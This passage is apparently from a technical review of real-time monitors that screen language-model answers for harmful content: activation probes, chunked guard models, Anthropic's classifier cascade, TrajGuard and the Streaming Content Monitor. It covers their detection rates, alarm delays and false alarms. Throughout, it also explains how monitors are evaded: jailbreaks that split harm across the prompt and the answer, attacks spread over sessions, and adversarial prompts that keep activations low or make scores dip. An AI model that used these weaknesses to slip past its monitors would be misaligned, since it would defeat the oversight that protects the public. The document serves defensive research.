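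Ronchetti reports AUROC, the probability that a monitor scores a random harmful text above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. Across two small open models, AUROC for harmful content fell from 0.742 on texts of up to 256 tokens to 0.554 on texts of more than 1,000. Two changes restored it:

| Method, on texts of more than 1,000 tokens | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Last token, compared with short examples | 0.554 |
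| Last token, compared with long examples | 0.722 |
| Every 256th token, compared with long examples, mean of the two highest scores | 0.828 |

The first change has little to do with dilution. Activations shift as texts get longer, so short examples are a poor standard for judging a long text. Reading every 256th token looks more like a remedy for dilution, but this benchmark can't establish that because its long harmful prompts were harmful throughout. We know this because a separate text classifier could detect the harm about equally well from the first, middle or last 256 tokens. The extra readings may have only averaged out some noise. The longest test text also had only about 6,500 tokens.

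Length can also mislead a probe in other ways. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied probes for prompt injections, which are malicious instructions planted in material that an agent reads. A simple classifier that used only the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts, with no activations, reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the usual test. Probes trained in the usual way still flagged a median of 80% of the same moments when the injection was removed. Training on these clean versions and on harmless text with the same formatting reduced this to 17%, although some of the improvement came from a change of classifier. A different window wouldn't have fixed these false alarms, because the probes had learned features of the conversation as well as the injection.

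The meaning of an activation can also change during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a linear classifier on Google's Gemma 3 to separate true answers from false ones. They applied it at successive points in conversations where a model claimed, for example, to be conscious. For questions about the topic of the conversation, the classifier's outputs reversed, so that it labeled false answers as true. Its outputs for general science questions stayed roughly the same. A probe could therefore be wrong late in a conversation even if it is applied to the right token. The experiments don't show whether probes for harmful intent can reverse in this way.

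The idea of dilution also applies to probes, at least to those that average over a long text or read only its end. But an operator can't use a text monitor's miss rate after 800,000 tokens to predict how a probe will do at that length, and probes have problems of their own that a test of text monitors would not reveal.

### Splitting the text into chunks

If harmless text is the problem, one remedy is to show the monitor less of it at a time. *LongGuard* cuts each text into chunks of 64 to 512 words, runs the guard model on each one and labels the whole text unsafe if any chunk is unsafe. Its second method keeps the text whole and enlarges the differences between attention scores in the heads that focus on unsafe passages, which sharpens their attention. Both methods choose their settings by the length of the text, and both keep the model's original verdict if it was already "unsafe".

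Averaged over six models and five benchmarks, chunking improved the main detection measure by 22 points and sharpening by 13. Chunking helped most where the original model was weak, and it did not improve PolyGuard-7B, which already performed fairly well on long texts. At the longest length, chunking required the model to process 2.9 times as many tokens, compared with 1.8 times for sharpening. Sharpening needs access to the model's internals, while chunking works with any guard model.

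The price of chunking is more false alarms, because every chunk is another chance to be wrong. On the main test, chunking raised the share of safe texts flagged from 16.9% to 29.4%, while sharpening raised it to 21.9%. With fixed chunk sizes, the effect of length is clear:

| Length of text | Safe texts flagged, 512-word chunks | Safe texts flagged, 64-word chunks |
|---|---|---|
| 256 words | 14.2% | 21.8% |
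| 4,096 words | 22.2% | 44.3% |
| 32,768 words | 34.9% | 75.5% |

These figures may be too favourable, because the researchers removed from the Wikipedia filler every passage that any guard model in a panel had marked unsafe. Real documents are not filtered this way, so an operator who splits them into hundreds of chunks could see false alarms rise faster.

The test also suited chunking because the unsafe samples were complete requests or answers from existing benchmarks. A chunk that contained a whole sample therefore contained everything needed to judge it. In Ronchetti's second task, by contrast, the monitor had to decide whether an answer at the end of a text agreed with an earlier passage. On texts of more than 1,000 tokens, reading every 256th token gave an AUROC of 0.562, compared with 0.607 for reading the last token alone. Nearly all the extra readings came before the answer, so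 they couldn't contain any information about it.

*OwlSight* (2026), a monitor for long chains of reasoning, splits only the reasoning into windows and repeats the task and the judging criteria in each one. Each window holds up to about 33,000 tokens, including the repeated material. Neighbouring windows overlap by about 6,000 tokens, so a short passage at a boundary still appears whole in one of them. Two related steps that are far apart can still end up in different windows.

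A monitor can also select evidence from across a run when the harm depends on distant parts of it. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested monitors on attacks spread over many sessions. When no single session looked harmful, a monitor that judged sessions separately and one that read the complete log each lost about half of their detections. Only a monitor that kept the 50 most informative fragments still performed well, though the test had just 54 scenarios of each kind.

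An operator who monitors activations can divide the scores into short windows without dividing the text, because the scores in each window still draw on the earlier context. They can't reflect later text, so if a harmless-looking step becomes harmful only because of what the agent does next, the monitor has to catch it at the later step.

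## Claude: a running score at every token

Anthropic, which develops Claude, monitors answers with short windows of this kind. A probe scores every token as Claude writes, and a running average smooths the scores. If the average gets too high, a second classifier helps decide whether to stop the answer. The system screens for answers that help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic began in early 2025 with two language models, one to check the prompt and one to check the answer. It replaced them because they were expensive and some attacks got past both.

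### Separate checks on the prompt and the answer

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the first system. Its constitution is a list of plain-language rules about permitted and restricted content. The researchers had language models write training examples from these rules, then fine-tuned two copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, on the examples. One copy classified the prompt. The other took only the answer as input and produced a score at each token, so the system could stop the answer at the first score above a threshold.

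In automated tests, a model guarded by this pair blocked 95% of jailbreaks, compared with 14% for the same model without it. The pair added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations. The 0.38% figure is rough because it represents only about 19 refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

Red-teaming of an earlier prototype showed that flagging an answer quickly is useless if the user keeps receiving text. A programming error had let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged an answer, so one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, a single method of attack that works on most questions in a field.

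Later tests found a more basic weakness in checking the prompt and the answer separately. A request can look harmless until the model begins to act on it, so a check of the prompt alone lets it through. The model can also write its answer in a form that makes sense only to someone who has seen the prompt, so a check of the answer alone may miss it. These attacks tend to make the model less capable. One reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a test of graduate-level science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another reduced it to 49%. The large difference between the two suggested to the researchers that attackers could find versions that reduce the model's capability less.

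Anthropic's remedy was the exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. It checks the prompt first, then the answer in small batches of tokens as Claude writes it. It needed no special training, since the existing prompt classifier also worked well on whole exchanges. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the separate classifiers and 2 in 226,000 attempts on the exchange classifier. A vulnerability counted as high-risk if one attack method obtained answers to more than five of eight test questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

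The rate fell by about half, but with so few cases the difference could be luck. At the old rate, 226,000 attempts would produce about four vulnerabilities, and two or fewer would turn up about a fifth of the time. The reasons for reading the two texts together are more persuasive than the count. The exchange classifier also used 50% more compute than the pair it replaced, because a larger model now processed the answers.

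### A cheaper monitor, first tried on prompts

Anthropic had already looked for ways to monitor with less compute. In a 2025 study, Cunningham and colleagues trained a linear probe to recognise prompts that asked about biological weapons. They trained it on the mean activation of each prompt and applied it in two ways. One version scored the mean activation of a new prompt. The other scored every token, took an EMA of the scores with a weight of 0.5, and kept the highest value.

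The version that used the mean did worse than the smallest separate classifier in the study, which used about 0.6% as much compute as the monitored model. The EMA version did better than a classifier that used 2% as much compute and worse than one that used 9%. Both versions came from the same training procedure, so the gap is good evidence that the mean was diluting the signal.

With a weight of 0.5, the EMA depends mostly on the last few tokens, but the researchers limited the effect of stray spikes by converting each score to a value between 0 and 1 before averaging. If one token scores 1 and all those before it score 0, the EMA rises only to 0.5. Three tokens in a row that score 1 raise it to 0.875.

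Another method added a question to the end of the prompt, asking whether the text was harmful, and applied a probe to the last token. This did about as well as the EMA probe. A last-token probe can therefore work if the prompt leads the model to gather the relevant information there. But by the study's illustrative estimates, processing the question took about 3% of the model's computation, compared with 0.1% for the EMA probe.

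The study also used the EMA probe to choose which prompts to send to a much larger classifier. This reduced compute more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance. However, the people who wrote the test attacks had been attacking other Claude models and knew nothing about the probes. A cascade may be easier to beat than these results suggest, because an attacker who fools the probe never faces the larger classifier.

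### Whole-exchange labels and unfinished answers

An operator can judge a complete prompt, but a monitor that can stop an answer has to judge unfinished text. The training data for Claude's probe had only one label for each whole exchange, so a harmful exchange was labelled harmful even if its first hundred tokens were harmless.

Consider two exchanges that begin with the same harmless words. One later becomes harmful and the other doesn't. The shared tokens have the same activations in both, because no token can attend to later ones, so the probe has to give them the same score. Suppose training compares that score with the label at every token. If p is the probability of harm that the probe assigns to a shared token, the two exchanges together contribute a loss of

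−ln p − ln(1 − p)

Training minimizes the loss, and this loss is smallest at p = 0.5, so the probe learns to score a harmless opening as half harmful.

The 2025 answer classifier had the same kind of labels. Sharma and colleagues trained it to predict from each unfinished answer whether the complete answer would be harmful. Over the first three-quarters of training, they gradually replaced the current prediction with the highest one so far. This matches how the system is used, where one high score is enough to stop the answer. They made the change gradually because if only the highest prediction counts, training corrects the classifier at just one token per answer, which can make training unstable.

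The researchers behind *Constitutional Classifiers++* approached the problem differently. They made two changes to an ordinary linear probe. The first was to average its scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens during training. If zₜ is the score at token t, before the logistic function converts it to a probability, the average is

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Training ignores the first 15 positions, which don't yet have a full window. If an exchange has fewer than 16 tokens, the probe averages over all of them and makes one prediction.

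The second change was to give each position a different weight in the loss:

qₜ = e^(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ e^(z̄/τ)

loss = Σ qₜ ℓₜ

Here ℓₜ is the ordinary loss at position t, which is −ln p for a harmful exchange and −ln(1 − p) for a harmless one, with p calculated from z̄ₜ. The weights qₜ sum to 1 across the exchange, and the constant τ controls how much they are concentrated on high scores. A very small τ puts nearly all the weight on the highest average, and a very large τ weights all positions equally. The researchers set τ to 1.

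Suppose, as an invented example, that a harmful exchange opens with 100 harmless positions, where the average score is −4, followed by 20 harmful ones, where it is 3. These scores are good, so training should leave them alone. With equal weights, the loss is 3.36, nearly all of it from the opening, so training would push the opening's scores up. With the softmax weights, the opening receives 0.5% of the weight and the loss is 0.07.

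The softmax weights also penalize false alarms heavily. Suppose the harmless exchange also has 120 positions, and the average score is −4 at every position except one, where it is 3. The loss is 0.04 with equal weights but 2.75 with the softmax weights, which put 90% of the weight on that one position. The larger penalty suits a live monitor, because one false peak can interrupt a harmless answer however low the other scores are.

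The weights depend on the probe's own scores, so they differ little between tokens at the start of training, when all the scores are similar. The probe could also start by scoring the wrong tokens highest in a harmful exchange. Harmless exchanges should correct this if they contain similar tokens, because high scores there would produce a large loss. The method therefore needs harmless examples that resemble the innocent parts of harmful ones.

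Unlike the softmax rule that McKenzie and colleagues tested, these weights are used only during training, so the probe can compute a score before the text ends.

### How quickly the average reacts

In deployment, an exponential moving average (EMA) replaces the 16-token window because it stores less. The memory saved must be tiny compared with the activations themselves, so the benefit is mostly simpler software. The researchers didn't try an EMA in training because the window already worked well and was easy to implement.

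Any kind of averaging delays the alarm. If the scores jump from one steady level to a higher one at the first harmful token, a 16-token mean rises by one-sixteenth of the jump with each new token. An EMA that gives the newest score a weight of γ rises by 1 − (1 − γ)ⁿ of the jump after n tokens.

| Harmful tokens so far | 16-token mean | EMA, weight 0.5 | EMA, weight 0.118 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 50% | 12% |
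| 4 | 25% | 94% | 39% |
| 8 | 50% | 99.6% | 63% |
| 16 | 100% | over 99.9% | 87% |
| 32 | 100% | over 99.9% | 98% |

The weight of 0.118 is 2/(16 + 1). An EMA with this weight reduces the spread of independent random variation to a quarter of its original size, as a 16-token mean does. An EMA with a weight of 0.5 reduces it only to 0.58 of its original size, as a three-token mean does. The EMA with the 0.5 weight reacts quickly because it averages over little evidence, so it will raise more false alarms unless the threshold is higher.

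For the same amount of smoothing, the EMA moves faster than the window at first, but the window overtakes it at the thirteenth harmful token, when both have moved about 80% of the way from the harmless score to the harmful one. Which one raises the alarm first therefore depends on the threshold. If harmless tokens score −4 and harmful ones 3, the EMA with a weight of 0.118 crosses a threshold of 0 after 7 harmful tokens and the window after 10. With a threshold of 2, the EMA needs 16 tokens and the window 14.

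Anthropic has not published the weight of its live EMA, so these figures give only a range of possible delays. Even 16 tokens is short compared with a detailed technical answer, and with the 128 tokens that the programming error let through. The delay could be longer if the harmful content begins well before the probe's scores rise, and changing the average would do little to shorten it.

### What the tests of the probe measured

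The researchers trained the probe on activations from Claude Sonnet 4 and tested it on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not in the training data. They set each threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They then measured how many attacks still succeeded.

In this comparison, attacks succeeded most often against the probe trained with neither the window nor the softmax weights. Each helped on its own, and using both worked best. The combination also beat the loss based on the highest score so far, whether or not that loss included the gradual change that Sharma and colleagues had used. A window of about 16 tokens worked best, and performance got worse with no smoothing or too much.

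A probe that combined activations from every layer let about 1.4% of attacks succeed, and probes on fewer layers did worse. Training on more than about a quarter of the available data did not help further. The all-layer probe did better than a separate classifier about a third the size of Claude Haiku 4.5 and almost as well as a classifier made from Haiku 4.5, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

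The window-length result is less useful for setting up a live monitor than it looks, because it concerns the window used in training. The researchers tested the probe with an EMA, and the result doesn't show which EMA weight is best.

The tests also provide little information about delay, because the researchers counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged the exchange at any point. An alarm on the last line of a harmful answer counted as much as one on the first. They acknowledge that this may understate the attack success rate. Red-teaming the complete system is a better check, because the graders judged the answers that attackers obtained.

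The researchers also cut the texts in these tests to 20,000 tokens. In the Gemini study, a linear probe with an EMA raised many false alarms on far longer prompts. Claude's probe was trained differently, so it may do better, but these tests can't confirm that.

### The probe and the second classifier

The live system does not refuse an answer on the probe's score alone. When the running score crosses a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5 and combines the two scores:

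final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe's score thus still affects the decision after the probe has triggered the larger model. In the 2025 study, the decision depended only on the second classifier's score, and Cunningham and colleagues suggested using both scores as a possible improvement. In later tests, the probe and the Haiku classifier together did much better than either one alone, while combining two separate classifiers brought only a modest gain. The probe's scores matched the Haiku classifier's less closely than another separate classifier's scores did, so the probe was more likely to catch what the Haiku classifier missed. The researchers chose the best weights for each pair using the test data itself, which slightly inflates the results, but equal weights did nearly as well.

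Anthropic ran the cascade on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026 as a shadow deployment, which usually means that a system scores real traffic without acting on the scores. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the final refusal rate was 0.05%. At the same threshold, the probe alone would have refused about a hundred times as much traffic. The cascade lets an operator choose a sensitive threshold because the second classifier can read the exchange and filter out most of the false alarms.

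| System | Computation, relative to the separate classifiers | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

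The final system needs about 40 times less computation than the exchange classifier. The earlier cascade had already reduced computation 5.4-fold, partly through a newer classifier and more efficient software, and replacing its first-stage classifier with a probe explains the rest. If the Haiku classifier uses 1 unit of computation per exchange, a first-stage classifier that uses a third as much and passes on 10% of traffic brings the average to about 0.43 units. A probe that uses almost no computation and passes on 5.5% brings it to about 0.055, or one-eighth as much. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

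The same post reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate, comparing 0.05% with the 2025 system's 0.38%. Anthropic's later version of the separate classifiers refused 0.073%, so the reduction against that system is about a third. The cascade with a probe refused slightly more than the two systems just before it. Its main advantage is that it takes little compute.

The January 2026 preprint and the abstract in the final conference proceedings both describe the final system, the cascade with a probe. The abstract on the conference website describes a different system, the cascade of two exchange classifiers, so its figures (a 5.4-fold saving, a refusal rate of 0.036% and more than 560,000 red-teaming queries) don't apply to the final system.

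### How much the red-teaming shows

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system, and nobody found a method that got it to answer all eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model. They found one high-risk vulnerability, the lowest rate per attempt of the four systems. But at the separate classifiers' rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. At the earlier cascade's rate, the average would be 1.7, so finding only one would be ordinary.

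These results give no sign that replacing the first classifier with a probe that uses much less compute made the system easier to break, but they can't establish that it made the system safer. The test conditions also changed between systems, although some changes should have helped the attackers. For both cascades, Anthropic gave red-teamers sample questions with their grading criteria and offered larger rewards for attacks that worked on every question.

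A bounty programme may also miss jailbreaks that determined experts can find. People outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two exchange classifiers, using automated tools and substantial effort. By October 2026, Anthropic had built its own automated red-teaming system and compared it with bounties against its biological weapons classifiers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says the company considers that it has met its goal of matching or exceeding what all its bounty participants could find together.

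### Alarms on newer Claude models

An alarm doesn't always lead to a refusal. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that an alarm on Claude Fable 5 sends the request to a weaker model, Claude Opus 5. After a false alarm, the user therefore gets a somewhat worse answer instead of none, which makes a sensitive threshold easier to justify. In a post on the same model's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic acknowledges that it accepts more false alarms than on earlier models to miss fewer dangerous requests. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company's description of these classifiers as "separate AI systems" that extend its earlier work. That description doesn't specify whether a probe still does the first screening.

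Anthropic also checks conversations after the answer is complete. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) follow each of Claude's responses with a short instruction to assess the conversation. This takes little extra compute because Claude has already processed the text. On Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with the other classifier, which can be wrong.

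An assessment at this stage comes too late to stop the response being assessed. It can still help against misuse that continues over many responses or accounts, and since June 2026 Anthropic has used it to find large-scale misuse that its other methods had missed. A running score is more useful when a single response could cause harm.

Anthropic now also reads activations for signs that Claude itself is misbehaving. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that text monitors may become less useful as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. Some of Anthropic's production monitors are now based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough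 to be a primary line of defence.

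## TrajGuard: a sliding window over the answer

Like the monitor on Claude, *TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, April 2026) smooths a score over the most recent tokens and sends suspicious answers to a language model. It computes the score without a trained probe, by measuring whether the activations are closer to those of harmful or harmless requests. The alarm goes off only if the score stays high for three tokens in a row.

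### Drift during decoding

TrajGuard's design is based on a comparison of activations for ordinary harmless instructions, openly harmful ones and jailbreak prompts. Activations for the jailbreak prompts overlapped with those for the harmless instructions, but drifted towards the harmful region once the model began to answer. The researchers explain that an attacker can disguise the request, but the model has to write out the harmful steps for the answer to be useful.

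On average, Llama-2-7B stayed on the safe side for more than 37 tokens, while Vicuna-7B crossed over almost at once.

The prompts may still contain enough information to catch an attack. In the same study, the guard model Qwen3Guard, which checked only the prompt, reduced the average jailbreak success rate from 65% to 8%. Most of Alfano and colleagues' detections also came before the answer began. The disguise may work better against a simple distance measure than against a trained classifier.

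### From distance to alarm

To define the two regions, the researchers used 8,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful instructions. They left out harmful answers because models often refuse to write them. At each monitored layer, they compressed the activations to 64 numbers and calculated each group's mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which records how the numbers vary together. The distance from a compressed activation z to a group is

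d = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

This is the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to a deviation in a direction where the group varies little. A deviation of 2 counts as a distance of 4 where the group's standard deviation is 0.5, but as a distance of only 0.5 where the standard deviation is 4. The risk score is the distance to the harmless group minus the distance to the harmful one, so it rises as the answer drifts toward the harmful group.

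TrajGuard uses eight layers, chosen with a separate set of jailbreaks. The paper calls the method "training-free" because it learns no classifier weights, but it still needs thousands of labelled instructions and some example attacks.

For each new token, the system works as follows:

1. It averages the activations of the last three tokens and computes the risk score at each of the eight layers.
2. At each layer, it takes a trimmed mean of the last eight scores, which leaves out the most extreme values. It then averages the results across layers.
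3. It updates an EMA, giving the new result a weight of 0.2.
4. If the EMA is at or above the threshold for three tokens in a row, it pauses generation.
5. A language model reads the prompt and the unfinished answer and labels the answer safe or unsafe. An unsafe verdict ends the answer. A safe verdict resets the EMA to zero, clears the count of high scores and lets generation continue.

In the main tests, the judge was the monitored model itself, with separate instructions.

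The smoothing inevitably delays the alarm. Suppose the risk score jumps from zero to a steady high level and the threshold is half that level. Ignoring the trimming and the three-token average, the EMA crosses the threshold at the eighth token, and the alarm comes at the tenth.

### The persistence rule and the reset

The researchers varied the window and the number of consecutive high scores on Vicuna-7B. In these tests, they counted false alarms as the increase over the unguarded model, after the judge's decision.

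| Window | High scores in a row | Attacks that succeeded | Added false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 tokens | 1 | 2% | 8.9 points |
| 8 tokens | 3 (default) | 5% | 1.5 points |
| 8 tokens | 5 | 10% | 0.8 points |
| 4 tokens | 3 | 7% | 2.4 points |
| 12 tokens | 3 | 3% | 1.3 points |

Requiring five high scores instead of three doubled the success rate of attacks. Liu and colleagues attribute this to later alarms, but two more tokens would rarely be enough to complete a harmful answer. A more likely reason is that some scores fell below the threshold before the fifth token, so the alarm never went off. The 12-token window did better on both measures than the 8-token one, which the researchers kept to limit delay. They don't report how much delay it saved.

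The reset prevents one false alarm from causing a string of others. It also discards real evidence if the judge was wrong, perhaps because the answer had not yet become explicit. The score can recover fairly quickly, though. The next alarm comes six tokens after the reset if the windowed score stays at twice the threshold, or 13 tokens after if it stays only 10% above.

### Results on four small models

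The main tests used 12 types of jailbreak, 100 harmful behaviours and four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Vicuna. TrajGuard reduced the average attack success rate from 65% to about 5%, ranging from 2% on Llama 2 to 10% on Mistral. The reported "defense rate" of 95% includes attacks that would have failed anyway. TrajGuard prevented about 92% of the attacks that succeeded on the unguarded models.

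For most attack types, the alarm came after an average of about 18 to 33 tokens. It took longest, about 86 tokens, for DeepInception, which hides the request in elaborate role-play. These figures count from the start of the answer, so they don't measure how long the alarm took once harmful content appeared. If an answer begins with 70 tokens of harmless story, an alarm at token 86 comes only about 16 tokens after the harmful content starts.

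TrajGuard reduced the success rate of attacks written in a cipher from 29% to 14%. Llama Guard 3, a guard model that checked only prompts, didn't reduce it at all. Replacing TrajGuard's original judge with a version of Qwen3Guard trained on similar attacks lowered the rate to about 7%, so in many of the attacks that had succeeded against TrajGuard, the distance monitor had probably raised an alarm and the original judge had dismissed it.

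The comparison with the guard models is somewhat unfair, because they weren't given the answers. The study doesn't show whether TrajGuard would beat a good text classifier that checked the answer as the model wrote it.

TrajGuard added no false alarms on 200 ordinary instructions, and it raised the false positive rate by 1.5 percentage points on 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous. But the unguarded Vicuna-7B already had a false positive rate of 37% on the second set, presumably because it refused so many of the questions itself. Stopping an answer that was already a refusal may not raise the rate, so the 1.5-point increase may understate how often TrajGuard stops answers to harmless questions.

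All four models date from 2023 or 2024. A test on Qwen3-32B, a larger and newer model, also found an average attack success rate of 5%. (The text has 0.05%, but the table reports rates as fractions, so 0.05 means 5%.) The paper gives no result for Qwen3-32B without TrajGuard, so we can't tell how many attacks TrajGuard stopped.

None of the attackers adapted their prompts to the monitor. The researchers acknowledge that someone with full access to the model and the defence could search for prompts that keep the activations out of the harmful region. Such an attacker might also try to make the score dip every third token.

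### Judging on alarm or every 40 tokens

To see what each part contributed, the researchers tested Vicuna-7B without the judge and then with a judge that read the text every 40 tokens instead of waiting for an alarm. They limited answers to 128 tokens.

| Version | Added false alarms | Added time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Distance monitor, no judge | 18.4 points | 0.8 ms |
| Judge every 40 tokens | 1.0 point | 750 ms |
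| Judge on alarm | 1.0 point | 190 ms |

The distance monitor adds almost no overhead but is too unreliable to stop answers by itself. Adding the judge removes most of its false alarms. If the judge runs every 40 tokens, it runs at most three times in a 128-token answer, so each check must take at least 250 ms. Running the judge only when the monitor raises an alarm therefore took less time than checking every answer once.

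The saving depends on what users ask. TrajGuard called the judge about 6 times per 100 ordinary instructions, but 47 times per 100 harmless questions that sounded dangerous. A service that handles many medical or security questions would save less.

The paper also reports an overhead of 5.2 ms per token, which would add up to 666 ms over a full 128-token answer. The two figures are consistent only if the answers averaged about 37 tokens or the tests differed in some other way. Neither figure measures the overhead for an answer of several thousand tokens. An answer that long would need many more fixed checks, but if it were harmless, it would also give the distance monitor more chances to raise a false alarm.

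Checking at fixed intervals can also delay the verdict. The first check comes at token 40, later than the average alarm for most attack types, and harmful text that begins just after a check isn't examined until the next one. But fixed checks can catch a harmful answer that never triggers the distance monitor. The researchers report no attack success rate for the fixed-interval version, so it is unclear how many attacks each approach would miss.

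### The Streaming Content Monitor

The Streaming Content Monitor (SCM) also scores every token, but it reads text instead of the monitored model's activations, so it can monitor a model whose activations are unavailable. However, the operator has to run a second model. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, June 2025) describes versions of SCM fine-tuned from Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

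Its training data, FineHarm, consists of about 29,000 prompts and answers with a label for every token. A language model first labelled each sentence as harmful or harmless. The researchers then marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives in harmful sentences as harmful, and everything else as harmless. They also tried having a language model delete the fewest words needed to make an answer harmless, but those labels were less reliable.

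During training, SCM also predicts whether the complete answer is harmful. One part of the loss encourages the two kinds of prediction to agree:

loss = −ln(1 − h + hm)

Here h is the predicted probability that the whole answer is harmful, and m is the highest token score. If h is 0.9 and m is only 0.2, the loss is 1.27. Raising m to 0.95 reduces the loss to 0.05. This lets training adjust the token scores using the outcome of the whole answer, although SCM has only the text generated so far when it runs.

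SCM stops an answer once it has flagged a set number of tokens, four in the main tests. The flagged tokens don't have to be consecutive, unlike TrajGuard's high scores, and the count never resets. Raising this threshold from one to ten increased the share of alarms that were correct from about 84% to 98%, but reduced the share of harmful answers caught from 99% to 91%.

A running count of flags is more likely to cause a false alarm in a long answer. Suppose each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flagged. The chance of at least four flags is about one in 100,000 in a 128-token answer, but 57% in a 4,000-token answer. Three flags in a row would still be extremely rare in the longer answer. However, false flags tend to cluster in practice, so TrajGuard's rule gives less protection than this calculation suggests.

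On the FineHarm test set, SCM needed an average of 18% of a harmful answer to detect it. Harmful answers in FineHarm average about 416 words, so 18% is roughly 75 words. SCM detected about half of the harmful answers within their first 10% and more than 80% within their first 30%.

These results may overstate how well SCM recognises the onset of harm. The *SingProbe Technical Report* reports that manual inspection of FineHarm found substantial label noise. It also notes that most unsafe answers in existing datasets become harmful near the start, so a monitor can seem to detect harm quickly by reacting to the prompt.

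*NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly. Human annotators marked the first unsafe token in 300 answers, and SCM tended to stop the answer before that token. An early alarm might be a correct prediction, since SCM's training encourages it to anticipate harm, or it might be a reaction to a suspicious word. One FineHarm answer contains sorted numbers and a poem about the ocean, followed by instructions for breaking into an email account. An alarm 18% of the way through would interrupt it before the harmful part.

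Fang and colleagues also found that SCM averaged an F1 score of 74.5 on three outside sets of answers, compared with more than 95 for harmful answers in its own test. F1 combines the share of harmful answers caught with the share of alarms that are correct. SCM did about as well as competing token-level monitors, which scored between 73 and 77 on the same outside sets, and its own test was much easier than those sets.

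### Why training on complete answers causes late alarms

Results from Li and colleagues mainly show that a classifier trained on complete answers stops many harmless ones when it is applied to unfinished answers. One with 7 billion parameters caught 98% of the harmful answers but also stopped 37% of the harmless ones, compared with about 2% for SCM. Li and colleagues make a different criticism, that such a classifier stops harmful answers late because it needs most of the text to judge well.

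A classifier that has never trained on unfinished text can give erratic scores partway through an answer. To prevent false alarms, the operator has to raise the threshold above those scores. A harmful answer's score may then cross the threshold only near the end, or not at all.

In *Run One, Get Two*, Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026) trained a small add-on that reuses the monitored model's computations to produce a safety score. One version had labels only at the end of each prompt and answer, while the other also had labels at up to 128 positions within the answer. The two did about equally well on complete answers. With both thresholds set to flag at most 5% of safe answers, the extra labels raised the share of harmful answers caught during generation from 19.9% to 83.5%.

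Delay also depended on whether the labels marked where the unsafe content began. In a single pilot run without that marking, the monitor caught 85% of harmful answers, but with a median delay of 25 tokens. The median fell to 5 tokens when the labels marked the onset.

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of sentence-level monitoring, also found that a model raised alarms later when it was trained only on complete answers than when the same model was trained on unfinished answers too. On one public test set, the first alarm came at sentence 8.9 on average with only complete answers and at sentence 2.6 with unfinished answers included. On the researchers' own test set, the improvement was much smaller, from sentence 2.2 to 1.7. They don't give false alarm rates for the version trained only on complete answers, so the other version's earlier alarms may come partly from a greater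 tendency to raise alarms on any answer.

Even with better labels, a token-by-token monitor has no access to text the model hasn't written yet. According to *FreoStream* (2026), this is why such monitors stop sensitive but harmless answers and do worse against jailbreaks.

### What a reader has seen by token 30

Thirty tokens are usually 20 to 25 English words. In one of TrajGuard's published examples, the system stopped Llama 2 after 16 tokens. By then the answer had only announced a tutorial on manipulating people, using the opening words the attacker had told the model to use, so a reader would have learned nothing useful.

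Other answers could reveal more, such as the name of a chemical or a short command, in the same space. TrajGuard's tests don't show how often this happened. An attack counted as successful only if GPT-4o gave the answer the highest harmfulness score, so an answer that revealed one useful detail before the alarm could still count as a failed attack.

Measuring delay from the onset of unsafe text better shows how much harmful text gets through. Zibakhsh and colleagues used 813 answers with the first unsafe sentence marked. For the three monitors they compared, the median delay was 5 to 7 tokens when the threshold allowed 5% false alarms. At 1%, it was about 8 to 17 tokens, and the monitors caught only 49% to 61% of the harmful answers. Qwen3Guard-Stream, the slowest of the three at the 1% setting, has its own persistence rule, which requires two unsafe tokens in a row.

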